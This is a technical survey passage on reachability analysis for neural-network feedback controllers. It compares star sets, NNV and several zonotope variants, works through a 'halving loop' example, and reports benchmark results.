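The point α = 1, β₁ = 0, β₂ = 1 satisfies all the constraints and reaches 0.5, so 0.5 is the maximum. By symmetry the minimum is −0.5, and the enclosure [−0.5, 0.5] is exact even though the analysis relaxed both neurons. The relaxation also allows transitions the real system can't make. At x = 0, for example, the triangles allow β₁ = 0.5 and β₂ = 0, which would move the state to 0.25 instead of 0. The resulting states lie inside the true range, so they don't affect the bounds.

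This result depends on both lower inequalities. DeepPoly, a method that computes linear bounds without solving linear programs, keeps only one of them for each neuron. If it kept β ≥ 0 for both neurons, the upper bound would become α + (1 − α)/4, which reaches 1 at α = 1. The enclosure would then stay at [−1, 1] at every step.

The pseudocode of Tran and colleagues has a misprint in the third inequality. The constant is printed as rl(1 − c_i)/(r − l) but should be r(c_i − l)/(r − l). With the printed value, the star for the halving loop would be empty, and an empty set passes every safety check.

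In the ACAS Xu experiments in the 2020 tool paper, the triangle relaxation was faster than the exact method but proved fewer cases. Property 3 holds for 42 of the 45 networks. The exact method proved all 42 cases and took 1,371 s for the whole set, while the triangle method proved 29 and took 52 s. For property 4, which also holds for 42 networks, the exact method took 470 s, and the triangle method proved 32 cases in 19 s.

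### Saving linear programs

Much of the computation goes into finding the range of each neuron's input, but many of these ranges don't need to be exact. A neuron matters for splitting or relaxation only if its input can take both signs, so *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) computes exact ranges only where a split may occur. Manzanas Lopez, Choi and colleagues (2023) describe in *NNV 2.0* how the tool preselects these neurons. It stores a zonotope around each star and uses it to get rough bounds without optimisation. If these bounds exclude zero, the sign of the neuron's input is certain.

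NNV can also replace a user-chosen share of the remaining linear programs with rough bounds, a method called relax-star. On property 3, replacing a quarter of them reduced the number of networks proved from 29 to 8, while the reported time fell only from 0.637 to 0.619 s. This is a poor trade-off for networks as small as ACAS Xu. The developers introduced relax-star for image segmentation networks, which require far more linear programs.

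### Closing the loop with a linear plant

Suppose the plant is x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k and the current states form a star with centre c and basis matrix V. The network analysis returns one or more stars of control inputs, each with its own centre c̃, basis matrix Ṽ and predicate P̃. Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, use the fact that states and inputs are functions of the same predicate variables. The next states for one input star form the star with

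centre Ac + Bc̃, basis matrix AV + BṼ, predicate P̃.

P̃ contains all the inequalities of the original state star and those added by the splits, so it selects exactly the states that lead to the inputs in question, and no state is paired with another state's input.

In the exact analysis of the halving loop, V = 1 and Ṽ = −1, so the new basis vector is 1 + 0.5·(−1) = 0.5. In the triangle version, the state has coefficients (1, 0, 0) for (α, β₁, β₂) and the input has (0, 1, −1). Adding half the input's coefficients to the state's gives (1, 0.5, −0.5), the coefficients of the expression in the linear program above. Using separate ranges for x and u gave [−1.5, 1.5] for the next state.

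Repeating the exact step gives the exact reachable set of the discrete-time loop, which leaves out a continuous plant's motion between readings.

### Merging stars between steps

Each star of states can split again at the next control step, so exact analysis slows down as the horizon grows. To reduce computation, NNV can instead merge all stars into one set after every step. This set is their interval hull, the smallest box that contains them, which NNV computes by linear programming. The convex hull would be the tightest convex set, but it is slow to compute for many stars.

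Merging stars can add points that the network never produces. If a network outputs |x| for x in [−1, 1], the pairs (x, |x|) form a V, which two stars represent exactly. Their convex hull fills in the V and adds points such as (0, 1). The box around them also adds (1, 0) and retains no relation between the two coordinates. Because the box uses new predicate variables, the tool can no longer trace an unsafe state back to the initial states that cause it. Within the next control step, however, the state and input again share variables. In the halving loop, which has only one state variable, merging adds no states because the box around [−0.5, 0] and [0, 0.5] is the exact set.

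Tran and colleagues measured the loss on an emergency braking system with two state variables, the car's speed and its distance to an obstacle. One network, with hidden layers of 50 and 30 neurons, sets the braking force. A second, with 80 neurons, computes the acceleration from this force and the car's speed. The initial distance was between 97 and 97.5 m, and the initial speed was between 25.2 and 25.5 m/s.

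Over 50 steps of 1/15 s, the exact analysis took 831 s and the merged version 104 s. Merging caused almost no error in the first 45 steps and very little in the last five. The errors of interval and polyhedron methods grew very large after two steps, because these methods lost the relation between speed and braking force when combining them as inputs to the second network. This system was a favourable case for boxes because it had only two state variables and a very narrow initial set. A box discards more information when many state variables depend on one another.

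### Nonlinear plants

A nonlinear plant does not map stars to stars, so NNV uses CORA to analyse the plant at each step. CORA linearises the dynamics and returns a sequence of zonotopes. Since every zonotope is a star, NNV can pass the last one directly to the network analysis for the next period.

Converting a star to a zonotope loses information because a zonotope cannot express the additional inequalities in the star's predicate, so NNV has to enclose the star in a larger set. CORA also takes the states and inputs as separate sets, which loses the dependency between them that the linear scheme preserves. As in the halving loop, exact network analysis can't restore it.

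*Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, by Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2022), covers both cases in one framework. It unrolls the feedback loop into a chain that alternates between network layers and differential equations. The tool propagates stars through the network layers and the linear differential equations, and uses CORA's zonotopes or polynomial zonotopes for the nonlinear ones.

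### Adaptive cruise control

NNV's developers tested the nonlinear scheme on the cruise control problem in 2019. The front car brakes with a commanded acceleration of −2 m/s², and a small drag of 0.0001v² on both cars makes the plant nonlinear. Tran and colleagues divided the front car's initial positions, from 90 to 110 m, into ten ranges of 2 m and analysed each with four controllers.

| Hidden layers × neurons per layer | Ranges proved safe, out of 10 | Time per range |
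|---|---|---|
| 3 × 20 | 9 | 210–265 s |
| 5 × 20 | 10 | 289–360 s |
| 7 × 20 | 7 | 393–598 s |
| 10 × 20 | 5 | 1,762–3,852 s |

The analysis returned "uncertain" for every range it could not prove safe, and these were the ranges with the smallest initial gaps. The developers remark that larger controllers are not necessarily better at keeping the system safe. Their simulations instead suggest a limit of the analysis, since random runs found no violation by any controller for front-car positions between 70 and 110 m. Violations appeared only between 65 and 70 m, where all four controllers failed. The analysis can accumulate more error on a larger network, which could explain the results in the table even if the controllers are equally safe.

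The 2020 experiment used a harder scenario and compared two plant models. The front car braked at −5 m/s², and the initial gap was between 59 and 62 m, down from at least 79 m in the earlier test. The controller had five layers of 20 neurons. Tran and colleagues varied the front car's initial speed in steps of 1 m/s. They used the merged scheme. Whenever it could not prove safety, they simulated the system from 1,000 random initial states to look for a violation.

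| Front car's initial speed (m/s) | Linear plant, discrete time | Nonlinear plant, continuous time |
|---|---|---|
| 29–30 | safe, 9.6 s | unsafe, 347 s |
| 28–29 | safe, 9.5 s | unsafe, 278 s |
| 27–28 | safe, 9.8 s | unsafe, 290 s |
| 26–27 | unsafe, 17.8 s | unsafe, 316 s |
| 25–26 | unsafe, 19.2 s | unsafe, 306 s |
| 24–25 | unsafe, 18.1 s | unsafe, 372 s |

The nonlinear analysis took about 23 times as long on average. Its verdicts surprised the developers, who attribute them to the drag term, which the model used to train the controller lacked. This explanation is doubtful because, for the same commands, a drag of 0.0001v² changes the position of a car travelling at 30 m/s by less than half a metre in 5 s, and it slows both cars. Either the linear system satisfies the specification by a very small margin, or some other difference between the two set-ups contributes to the result.

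### NNV since 2020

The first version, published in 2020, included exact and triangle-relaxed stars, convolutional networks and closed-loop analysis. In 2023, version 2.0 added recurrent networks, image segmentation networks, neural differential equations and relax-star. It also reads the standard file formats for networks and specifications. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues list hybrid automata among the plants it accepts.

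VeriVITAL's *NNV 3.0 Summary*, by the Vanderbilt group that develops the tool, lists the additions in the 2026 version. They include star sets for video and three-dimensional medical images, support for graph neural networks, and fairness proofs. The tool can also verify networks whose weights are uncertain, for example because of rounding or hardware faults. For problems too large for a full proof, it computes sets that contain the output with a chosen probability. This guarantee is statistical, so the sets are not sound in the sense used for reachable sets. None of the listed additions changes how NNV encloses the plant's reachable states, but VeriVITAL's *NNV* documentation still includes control systems among the supported applications.

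For networks without a plant, NNV now combines its methods in stages. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), NNV usually searches for a counterexample by simulation first, then tries relax-star, the triangle method and finally exact analysis, until one of them gives a conclusive result or time runs out. NNV took part in the 2025 competition for control systems but was not among the four tools that Sasaki and colleagues report on for 2026.

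## Zonotopes and their constrained and hybrid forms

Star sets get their precision from linear programs, which zonotopes avoid. A zonotope with centre c and generators g₁, …, g_p contains all points

x = c + ζ₁g₁ + … + ζ_p g_p, where each factor ζ_j lies between −1 and 1.

An affine map acts on the centre and generators just as it does for a star. Adding two independent zonotopes means adding their centres and combining their generators into one list. Both operations are exact. The range of a coordinate is its centre value plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its generator entries, so bounding a neuron's input takes one addition per generator. However, every zonotope is symmetric about its centre, so it can't represent even a triangle.

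### Neurons as parallelograms

When a neuron's input range [l, r] contains both signs, the graph of ReLU has a bend, and a tool that uses zonotopes has to enclose it in a symmetric shape. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, restate the standard solution, which Gagandeep Singh and colleagues published in 2018. It encloses the graph in a parallelogram. The upper side is the straight line from (l, 0) to (r, r), with slope λ = r/(r − l), and the lower side is the parallel line through the origin. The vertical distance between them is −lr/(r − l), so

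ReLU(z) ∈ λz + μ + με, with μ = −lr/(2(r − l)).

Here ε is a new factor between −1 and 1, and μ is both the offset and the size of the error. The parallelogram has twice the area of the triangle that star sets use. Near z = l it also allows negative outputs, which ReLU never produces.

For a sigmoid or tanh function φ, the formulas are

slope λ = min(φ′(l), φ′(r)),
offset = (φ(r) + φ(l) − λ(r + l))/2,
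error = (φ(r) − φ(l) − λ(r − l))/2.

Both curves are steepest at zero and flatten on either side, so their smallest slope on [l, r] occurs at one of the ends. Subtracting λz therefore leaves a function that never decreases, so its values at l and r bound it. The resulting enclosure has the exact output range, from φ(l) to φ(r).

This slope does not minimise the error in general, although *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* presents it as doing so. For tanh on [−1, 1], the slope is 0.42 and the error is 0.342. The slope of the line between the curve's ends, 0.76, reduces the error to 0.082 but makes the output range slightly too wide. In a feedback loop, the second slope can give a much tighter set. With the controller u = −tanh(x) and the plant from the halving loop, the true next set is [−0.62, 0.62]. The first slope gives [−0.96, 0.96]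 and the second gives [−0.66, 0.66].

### The halving loop with zonotopes

Write the initial set [−1, 1] as x = α, with α as its only factor. Both neurons have the input range [−1, 1], so λ = 1/2 and μ = 1/4:

ReLU(−x) ∈ −α/2 + 1/4 + ε₁/4,
ReLU(x) ∈ α/2 + 1/4 + ε₂/4.

Their difference is u = −α + ε₁/4 − ε₂/4, and the plant step gives

x + 0.5u = 0.5α + ε₁/8 − ε₂/8.

The next state is thus 0.5x ± 0.25, which lies in [−0.75, 0.75]. The same calculation applies to any symmetric interval, so each step multiplies the enclosure's width by 0.75.

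| Step | True reachable set | Separate ranges for x and u | Zonotope with α shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.5 | ±1.5 | ±0.75 |
| 2 | ±0.25 | ±2.25 | ±0.563 |
| 3 | ±0.125 | ±3.375 | ±0.422 |
| 10 | about ±0.001 | about ±57.7 | about ±0.056 |

The zonotope analysis proves that |x| stays below 2, which could not be proved from separate ranges. Its remaining error comes from giving each neuron its own independent factor, ε₁ or ε₂, so that the two neurons' errors add. Since ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2 and ReLU(−x) = −x/2 + |x|/2, both neurons actually deviate from their linear parts by the same amount, and the deviations cancel in the difference.

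### Order reduction

Every unstable neuron adds a generator to the zonotope. The halving loop gains two generators per step, but the competition's unicycle controller has 500 hidden neurons and runs 50 times, so it could add 25,000. Tools therefore limit the zonotope's order, which is the number of generators divided by the number of dimensions.

A common method, due to Antoine Girard, selects generators that are short or nearly parallel to an axis and replaces them with a box around their sum. The box needs only one generator per dimension. The resulting set is sound but larger. For example, the generators (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1) span a diamond, and the box around it has twice the area. This growth is another case of the wrapping effect, but it is limited to the small generators if the tool selects well.

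Reduction also discards dependencies because the box has new factors. The same happens when NNV merges stars. In the halving loop, merging the generators 0.5, 1/8 and 1/8 into a single generator of 0.75 leaves the range unchanged, but the result no longer shows which part of the state comes from α.

### JuliaReach's exchange between Taylor models and zonotopes

JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant, because the reachable sets of a nonlinear plant can be curved. *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes* (Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe, 2021) describes how to convert between the two at every control period. It uses structured zonotopes, which have two generators per dimension. The first half of the generators can point in any direction, and the second half form a box.

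To convert a Taylor model into a structured zonotope, the tool copies the constant terms into the centre and the linear coefficients into the free generators. It bounds the nonlinear terms by interval arithmetic, adds the remainder, and puts the result into the box, shifting the centre if necessary. In the paper's example the polynomials are

p₁ = 1.7 − 0.5x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.6x₁²,
p₂ = 1.2 + 0.3x₁ + 0.8x₂ + 0.6x₂²,

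with x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1]. Each quadratic term lies in [0, 0.6], or 0.3 ± 0.3. The zonotope therefore has centre (2, 1.5), free generators (−0.5, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.8), and a box of ±0.3 in each direction. This conversion loses the curvature of the set and all dependencies carried by the nonlinear terms.

The reverse conversion is exact for a structured zonotope. The free generators become linear coefficients again, and the box becomes the remainder. But the network's output is a zonotope with many generators, so JuliaReach must first reduce it to structured form by Girard's method, which can lose precision.

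One control period then consists of four steps:

1. Convert the state's Taylor model into a structured zonotope.
2. Propagate the zonotope through the network.
3. Reduce the output and convert it into a Taylor model for the control inputs.
4. Join this model to the original Taylor model of the state, and pass both to TMJets, the plant solver.

Step 4 uses the Taylor model from before step 1, so the zonotope conversion affects only the inputs. The dependencies among the state variables are preserved from period to period, and so are the linear dependencies among several control inputs. The dependency between state and input is lost because the inputs' Taylor model has its own variables. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* makes the same criticism, stating that the conversions preserve first-order dependencies but that passing through the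 network breaks them.

In the halving loop, the zonotope for u, −α + ε₁/4 − ε₂/4, has the range [−1.5, 1.5]. If α is replaced by a new variable unrelated to x, the next set is [−1.75, 1.75], which is wider than the one from interval arithmetic. Splitting the initial set into twenty pieces of width 0.1 narrows the next set to [−0.55, 0.55], because each state is then paired only with inputs meant for nearby states. Each piece still widens by at least half at every step, so splitting only postpones the growth. The competition's problems have mostly narrow initial sets and at most fifty control periods, which probably explains why the method works well on them.

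Schilling and colleagues tested it on a laptop with six problems from the 2021 competition and compared it with Sherlock, a tool that replaces the controller with a fitted polynomial.

| Problem | State variables | Hidden neurons | Sherlock | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 4 | 500 | 526 s | 93 s |
| TORA (a cart with a rotating weight) | 4 | 300 | 30 s | 2,040 s |
| Cruise control | 6 | 100 | 4 s | 1 s |
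| Single pendulum | 2 | 50 | 1 s | 1 s |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 50 | diverged after 6 s | 4 s |
| Airplane | 12 | 220 | diverged after 169 s | 29 s |

Without splitting, JuliaReach proved that three of the unicycle's four state variables end in the goal set, but the lower bound on the fourth was slightly too low. Splitting the initial set into 24 boxes completed the proof. TORA required far more splitting, which explains the long run time. Sherlock did not need to split the initial set for either problem, since its polynomial keeps the input linked to the state.

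Sherlock requires a ReLU at the network's output, so Schilling and colleagues modified the controllers in the last four rows. The modified loops violate the original specifications, so these rows compare only the computation of reachable sets. With the original controllers, JuliaReach was the first tool to analyse all the problems in that competition.

According to Sasaki and colleagues, JuliaReach still used this algorithm in 2026. In that year's runs, its Taylor models were linear in the initial deviations, so converting them to zonotopes lost no curvature. The developers also rewrote the Taylor model libraries, partly because changes to the Julia compiler had slowed the old code, and the rewrite made some benchmarks notably faster.

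### Symbolic zonotopes

A tool can preserve the link through the network by giving each factor a permanent name. A symbolic zonotope stores a centre, a generator matrix, and a list matching each column to its factor. When the tool adds two symbolic zonotopes, it adds the columns that belong to the same factor. Subtracting a factor s₁ from itself then gives 0, whereas subtracting the interval [−1, 1] from itself gives [−2, 2]. The calculation that gave [−0.75, 0.75] for the halving loop relied on this bookkeeping, because α had to be the same factor in x and in u.

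*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* applies the idea to the whole loop. One example has the plant x⁺ = sin(x) − u + 0.1w, where w is a disturbance in [−1, 1] and x starts in [0, 1]. The analysis encloses the separate parts as

x = 0.5 + 0.5s₁,
sin(x) = 0.45 + 0.42s₁ + 0.03s₄,
u = 0.1 + 0.2s₁ − 0.1s₂.

Combining them gives x⁺ = 0.35 + 0.22s₁ + 0.1s₂ + 0.03s₄ + 0.1s₅, where s₅ stands for the disturbance. The result has a radius of 0.45. If the analysis treated sin(x) and u as unrelated sets, the radius would be 0.85.

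Names also help within a control period, when the plant model takes several short steps with the same input. Suppose each step replaces x with −x + u, where x starts in [−1, 1] and u is a constant in [−1, 1]. After two steps, u cancels and x returns to its initial value. Symbolic zonotopes give the exact range [−1, 1], while tracking x and u as separate sets gives [−3, 3].

The experiments limited each zonotope to 200 factors and used the original initial sets without splitting. The analysis proved the unicycle problem in 21.4 s and TORA in 1.5 s, although TORA took 20,000 steps of 0.001 s. It could not prove one double-pendulum problem without splitting. These times are not directly comparable with JuliaReach's, because this analysis used a discrete-time version of each plant. The steps were small enough to make the discretisation error negligible in practice, but the analysis did not bound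 that error, so the proofs don't cover the continuous plant.

### Constrained zonotopes

Even with named factors, the enclosure of each ReLU neuron remains a parallelogram. A constrained zonotope can represent the tighter triangle because its factors must also satisfy linear equations:

x = c + Gξ, with every entry of ξ between −1 and 1 and Aξ = b.

G is the matrix of generators. With the equations, the set need not be symmetric, so constrained zonotopes can represent the same bounded polyhedra as stars. Affine maps and Minkowski sums remain as simple as for ordinary zonotopes, and intersecting the set with a half-space adds one factor and one equation. However, checking whether the set is empty requires solving a linear program.

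*Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2022) adapts both star algorithms, the exact one and the triangle relaxation. The relaxation adds four factors and three equations per unstable neuron. One factor represents the neuron's output, and the other three turn the triangle's inequalities into equations. For the halving loop, the relaxation adds eight factors and six equations and gives the exact range [−0.5, 0.5].

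For a linear plant, Zhang and Xu combine states and inputs through their shared factors, as NNV does with stars. They prove that the exact algorithm computes the reachable set without error. For a nonlinear plant, they linearise the dynamics and enclose the resulting error in another constrained zonotope. They tested this on only two steps of an oscillator.

Their main experiment used a double integrator, a point whose acceleration is the control input. It started with a position in [2.5, 3] and a velocity in [−0.25, 0.25], and ran for five steps. They compared their method with Reach-LP and Reach-SDP, which bound the closed-loop system's reachable sets using linear and semidefinite optimisation, respectively. The error is the excess size of the final enclosure relative to the exact reachable set, so 0.8 means that the enclosure is 80% too large.

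| Method | Time | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained zonotopes, exact | 1.214 s | 0 |
| Constrained zonotopes, triangle | 0.320 s | 0.8 |
| Reach-LP | 0.031 s | 330 |
| Reach-LP with splitting | 0.891 s | 19 |
| Reach-SDP | 56.03 s | 207 |
| Reach-SDP with splitting | 2,048.89 s | 11 |

Reach-LP is ten times faster than the triangle version, but its set is too large to be very useful here. The exact version takes only about four times as long as the triangle version, but this ratio would probably be higher with a larger network or a longer horizon, because the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

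### Hybrid zonotopes

Hybrid zonotopes store all those pieces in one object. They add binary factors, each of which must equal either −1 or 1:

x = c + Gξ + Hη, with Aξ + Bη = b,

where the entries of ξ lie between −1 and 1, and those of η are binary. Fixing η leaves an ordinary constrained zonotope, so a set with k binary factors can represent up to 2ᵏ of them. The graph of an unstable ReLU neuron consists of two line segments, and one binary factor selects between them. Each such neuron adds four continuous factors, one binary factor and three equations, so the exact description grows only in proportion to the number of unstable neurons.

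Hybrid zonotopes shift the hard computation from propagating the set to querying it. Checking whether the set is empty or finding the range of a coordinate requires a mixed-integer linear program, whose solution time can grow exponentially with the number of binary factors. In the halving loop, both neurons are unstable at every step, so after ten steps the set has 20 binary factors and about a million combinations of their values. Only two of these combinations, one for positive and one for negative states, contain more than the state 0. The exact star algorithm finds these two pieces at the first step and never splits again, whereas with a hybrid zonotope the solver must rule out the other combinations.

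*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses hybrid zonotopes to analyze controllers with memory. In a recurrent network, each layer receives the previous layer's current output and its own output from the previous time step. Both depend on the same initial state, and enclosing them separately would lose that dependency. The method represents them with shared factors and equations, so it combines only values that belong to the same run. It also avoids the usual step of copying the network for every time step. The same sets can also be used backward to find the initial states that lead to an unsafe region.

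The method also lets the user limit the number of binary factors. If a neuron's binary factor may take any value between −1 and 1, the triangle that encloses its two line segments replaces them. The algorithm ranks unstable neurons by the area of this triangle, |l|r/2, and keeps binary factors only for those with the largest areas. Raising the limit never enlarges the computed set, and the set is exact once every unstable neuron has a binary factor.

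In the main example, a recurrent controller with eight neurons steers two carts connected by springs and dampers. The number of unstable neurons rises from three at the second time step to nine at the fifth. The exact set at step five therefore has nine binary factors and up to 512 pieces, compared with at most four pieces when the number of binary factors is limited to two. The plotted exact sets lie inside the relaxed ones, but Zhang and Xu report neither run times nor how much larger the relaxed sets are. The sets are exact only for the trained loop, in which a second recurrent network, trained on randomly generated data, replaces the carts. The analysis does not bound how far this network departs from the carts' real motion.

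## Polynomial zonotopes and curved enclosures

Like hybrid zonotopes, polynomial zonotopes can closely enclose a curved reachable set, but they require only matrix operations rather than an optimisation solver. CORA uses them for both the plant and the network.

### Dependent and independent factors

A polynomial zonotope contains all points

x = c + m₁g₁ + … + m_k g_k + β₁h₁ + … + β_q h_q.

Each multiplier m_i is a product of powers of the dependent factors α₁, …, α_p, for example α₁³α₂, and the same α may appear in several multipliers. Each independent factor β scales only its own generator. Every α and β lies between −1 and 1. If every multiplier is a separate α, the set is an ordinary zonotope.

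A two-dimensional example has centre (0, 0), the generator (1, 0) with multiplier α, and the generator (0, 1) with multiplier α². Its points (α, α²) form the arc of y = x² from the earlier wrapping example. The set excludes (0, 1), which any convex set covering the arc must contain. Adding the independent generator (0, 0.1) thickens the arc into a curved band 0.2 high, which still excludes (0, 1).

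Althoff introduced polynomial zonotopes in 2013. His representation stored one generator for every combination of factors up to a chosen degree, which makes 30,045,015 generators for 20 factors and degree 10. In *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* (2019), Kochdumper and Althoff store only the combinations that occur, along with a matrix of their exponents. They also give each dependent factor a permanent number, as in symbolic zonotopes.

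The sparse form of a polynomial zonotope can represent any bounded polyhedron and the range of any Taylor model. The Taylor model's polynomial gives the dependent part, and the model's remainder gives one independent generator per dimension.

### Why polynomial maps are exact

Substituting one polynomial into another gives a polynomial. If x = 1 + α, then x² = 1 + 2α + α², which is a polynomial zonotope in the same factor α. To compute it, the tool only has to multiply generators and add exponents. Because x and x² share the factor α, each value of x stays matched to its square.

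Independent factors don't have this property. If x = α + β, the square contains the terms 2αβ and β². Keeping the result exact would require making β a dependent factor, which slows later calculations. CORA instead replaces αβ with a new independent factor and β² with 0.5 plus half of another. The computed range of x² is then [−2, 4], while the true range is [0, 4]. Kochdumper and Althoff keep both kinds of factor because calculations with dependent generators are exact but slow, while independent generators make them fast but often add error.

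Finding the exact range of a polynomial zonotope is also slow. CORA first encloses it in an ordinary zonotope, using the range [0, 1] for multipliers with only even exponents and [−1, 1] for all others. This treats the multipliers as unrelated, so the method gives [−2, 2] for α₁ − α₁α₂², although the exact range is [−1, 1].

### CORA's network analysis

The algorithm of Kochdumper and colleagues replaces each neuron's activation function with a quadratic and adds the error. For each neuron in a layer, it proceeds as follows:

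1. Apply the weights and the bias to the set from the previous layer. This gives the set of inputs z to the neuron.
2. Compute bounds l and r on z.
3. Choose a quadratic p(z) = a₁z² + a₂z + a₃ that approximates the activation function on [l, r].
4. Apply p to the input set.
5. Bound the difference between the activation function and p on [l, r], and add it as an independent generator, shifting the centre if necessary.

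The tool can choose the quadratic in three ways. Regression fits it to ten evenly spaced samples of the activation function by least squares. For ReLU, a closed formula gives the coefficients. For sigmoid and tanh, the tool can use the second-order Taylor expansion at the midpoint of [l, r]. In the developers' tests, the closed formula usually gave tighter sets than regression for ReLU, and regression usually gave tighter sets than the Taylor expansion for sigmoid and tanh. The tool can also try several options and keep the one with the smallest error.

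For ReLU, the difference in step 5 is quadratic on each side of zero, so its extremes can be found with elementary calculus. For sigmoid and tanh, the tool evaluates the difference on a fine grid. Because the slopes of both functions are bounded, the difference can change only by a limited amount between grid points, and the tool adds a margin of 0.001 to cover that change.

Step 4 makes the sets grow quickly. Squaring a set with 20 dependent generators can add 210 more, and squaring the resulting 230 can add 26,565. To limit this growth, CORA merges generators with the same exponents and applies order reduction after a layer. Order reduction turns the smallest dependent generators into independent ones. CORA can also use linear approximations in the later layers. For the ACAS Xu networks, the developers used quadratic approximations in the first two layers only.

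### The halving loop with quadratics

The closed formula for ReLU requires the parabola to touch zero at z = l, with slope zero, and to pass through (r, r). The first two conditions leave only multiples of (z − l)², and the third fixes the multiple:

p(z) = r(z − l)²/(r − l)².

On [−1, 1], the quadratic approximation of ReLU is p(z) = 0.25(z + 1)². The difference ReLU(z) − p(z) equals −0.25(z + 1)² for negative z and −0.25(z − 1)² for positive z, so it lies in [−0.25, 0]. Shifting p down by 1/8 therefore gives an error of ±1/8, compared with ±1/4 for the parallelogram of an ordinary zonotope on the same interval.

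In the halving loop, x = α and the two neurons receive −α and α:

ReLU(−x) ∈ 0.25(1 − α)² − 1/8 + β₁/8,
ReLU(x) ∈ 0.25(1 + α)² − 1/8 + β₂/8.

When the network subtracts the second from the first, the α² terms cancel, which leaves u = −α + β₁/8 − β₂/8. The plant step then gives

x + 0.5u = 0.5α + β₁/16 − β₂/16.

The next state is therefore 0.5x ± 0.125, with the range [−0.625, 0.625]. Each further step also multiplies the width by 0.625.

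| Step | True reachable set | Ordinary zonotope | Polynomial zonotope | Star set with triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.5 | ±0.75 | ±0.625 | ±0.5 |
| 2 | ±0.25 | ±0.563 | ±0.391 | ±0.25 |
| 3 | ±0.125 | ±0.422 | ±0.244 | ±0.125 |
| 10 | about ±0.001 | about ±0.056 | about ±0.009 | about ±0.001 |

The parabola follows the bend in ReLU more closely than a straight line does, so the error is half that of the ordinary zonotope. The remaining error again comes from giving the two neurons separate factors, although their deviations are equal.

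The triangle relaxation gives a tighter range here because it narrows to a point at both ends of [−1, 1], where the extreme next states occur. The band around the parabola has the same area but is 0.25 high everywhere. At x = 1, the triangles allow only the correct next state, 0.5, whereas the quadratics allow anything from 0.375 to 0.625. The quadratics are more precise at x = 0, with ±0.125 compared with ±0.25, but this doesn't affect the range.

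The closed formula works best when zero is near the middle of [l, r]. For l = −1 and r = 9, the difference between its quadratic and ReLU spans 1.87, compared with 0.9 for the linear approximation's parallelogram. The formula's quadratic becomes worse than the linear approximation once r exceeds about 4.4 times |l|.

### Closed-loop experiments

After analysing the network, CORA combines the state and the control input in one polynomial zonotope, whose common factors preserve the dependency between them. It then computes the flowpipe by polynomialisation, treating the held input as an extra state variable.

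Kochdumper and colleagues compared this method with published results for other tools, including POLAR and Verisig 2.0, which propagate Taylor models through the network. The table lists the fastest competing tool for each selected problem. B2 and B5 are small test systems with two and three state variables, respectively.

| Problem | Activation | Fastest other tool | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | ReLU | JuliaReach, 93 s | 3 s |
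| TORA | ReLU | Sherlock, 30 s | 13 s |
| Airplane | ReLU | JuliaReach, 29 s | 7 s |
| Cruise control | ReLU | JuliaReach, 1 s | 2 s |
| B5, 300 hidden neurons | sigmoid | POLAR, 25 s | 2 s |
| Cruise control | tanh | POLAR, 312 s | 2 s |
| B2, 40 hidden neurons | tanh | POLAR, 3 s | not verified |

The running times for the competing tools come from earlier papers and different computers, so small differences mean little. Hardware can't explain a factor of 150, however, as for cruise control with tanh. The developers attribute the advantage over POLAR and Verisig 2.0 to the error terms. Taylor model remainders grow rapidly because of wrapping, while independent generators can point in any direction and rotate with the set.

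### Raising the degree where it matters

A quadratic approximation may still be too coarse, but applying a polynomial of degree d to a set with h generators can produce a number of generators proportional to h^d. *Automatic Abstraction Refinement in Neural Network Verification using Sensitivity Analysis* (Ladner and Althoff, 2023) therefore starts with linear approximations everywhere and raises the degree only where this helps most. If the output set still overlaps the unsafe set, the algorithm raises the degree in one layer and analyses the network again, up to a maximum number of rounds.

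To choose which layer to refine, the method multiplies each neuron's approximation error by its sensitivity, which measures how strongly a small change in the neuron's input affects the network's outputs. Ladner and Althoff compared this rule with five others on random sigmoid networks. It gave the tightest result for nine of ten networks with 14 layers and all ten with eight, but only one of ten with four, counting linear and activation layers separately. In the deep networks, the refinement was up to a thousand times faster than raising every neuron's degree at once. Raising the degree for a whole layer usually worked better than selecting individual neurons, because the highest degree in a layer determines how many generators the layer produces.

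Refinement can also loosen the bounds on a neuron's input, because higher powers create more multipliers that the range calculation treats as unrelated. The algorithm therefore keeps the bounds from all earlier rounds and uses the tightest lower and upper ones. Ladner and Althoff prove that the output set converges to the exact one if the number of rounds, the number of generators and the precision of the error bounds can all increase without limit. In their comparison of selection rules, they stopped at degree 5 and a million generators, and in some runs order reduction made the set grow out of control earlier.

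On the closed-loop quadrotor problem, the enclosure exploded after a few control periods when CORA used only linear approximations, and CORA returned "unknown" after 15 s. Raising the approximation degree in the first activation layer was enough for CORA to verify the controller in 296 s, compared with 1,533 s for POLAR.

CORA still used polynomial zonotopes and automatic refinement in the 2026 competition. Sasaki and colleagues report that it verified the quadrotor in 33 s. It verified CartPole, a pole balanced on a cart, only after the developers shrank the initial set to 40% of its width in each dimension. The CartPole controller reads the state every 0.02 s for 10 s, so errors can build up over 500 control periods.

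### Taylor and Chebyshev polynomials

A Taylor polynomial matches a function at a single point, but reachability analysis needs an approximation that is accurate over a whole set. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) proves that this limits the width of the sets a Taylor polynomial can handle. Its main example is the gate σ(x/τ), where σ is the sigmoid. Controllers use such gates to blend two modes of operation, and a smaller τ makes the switch sharper.

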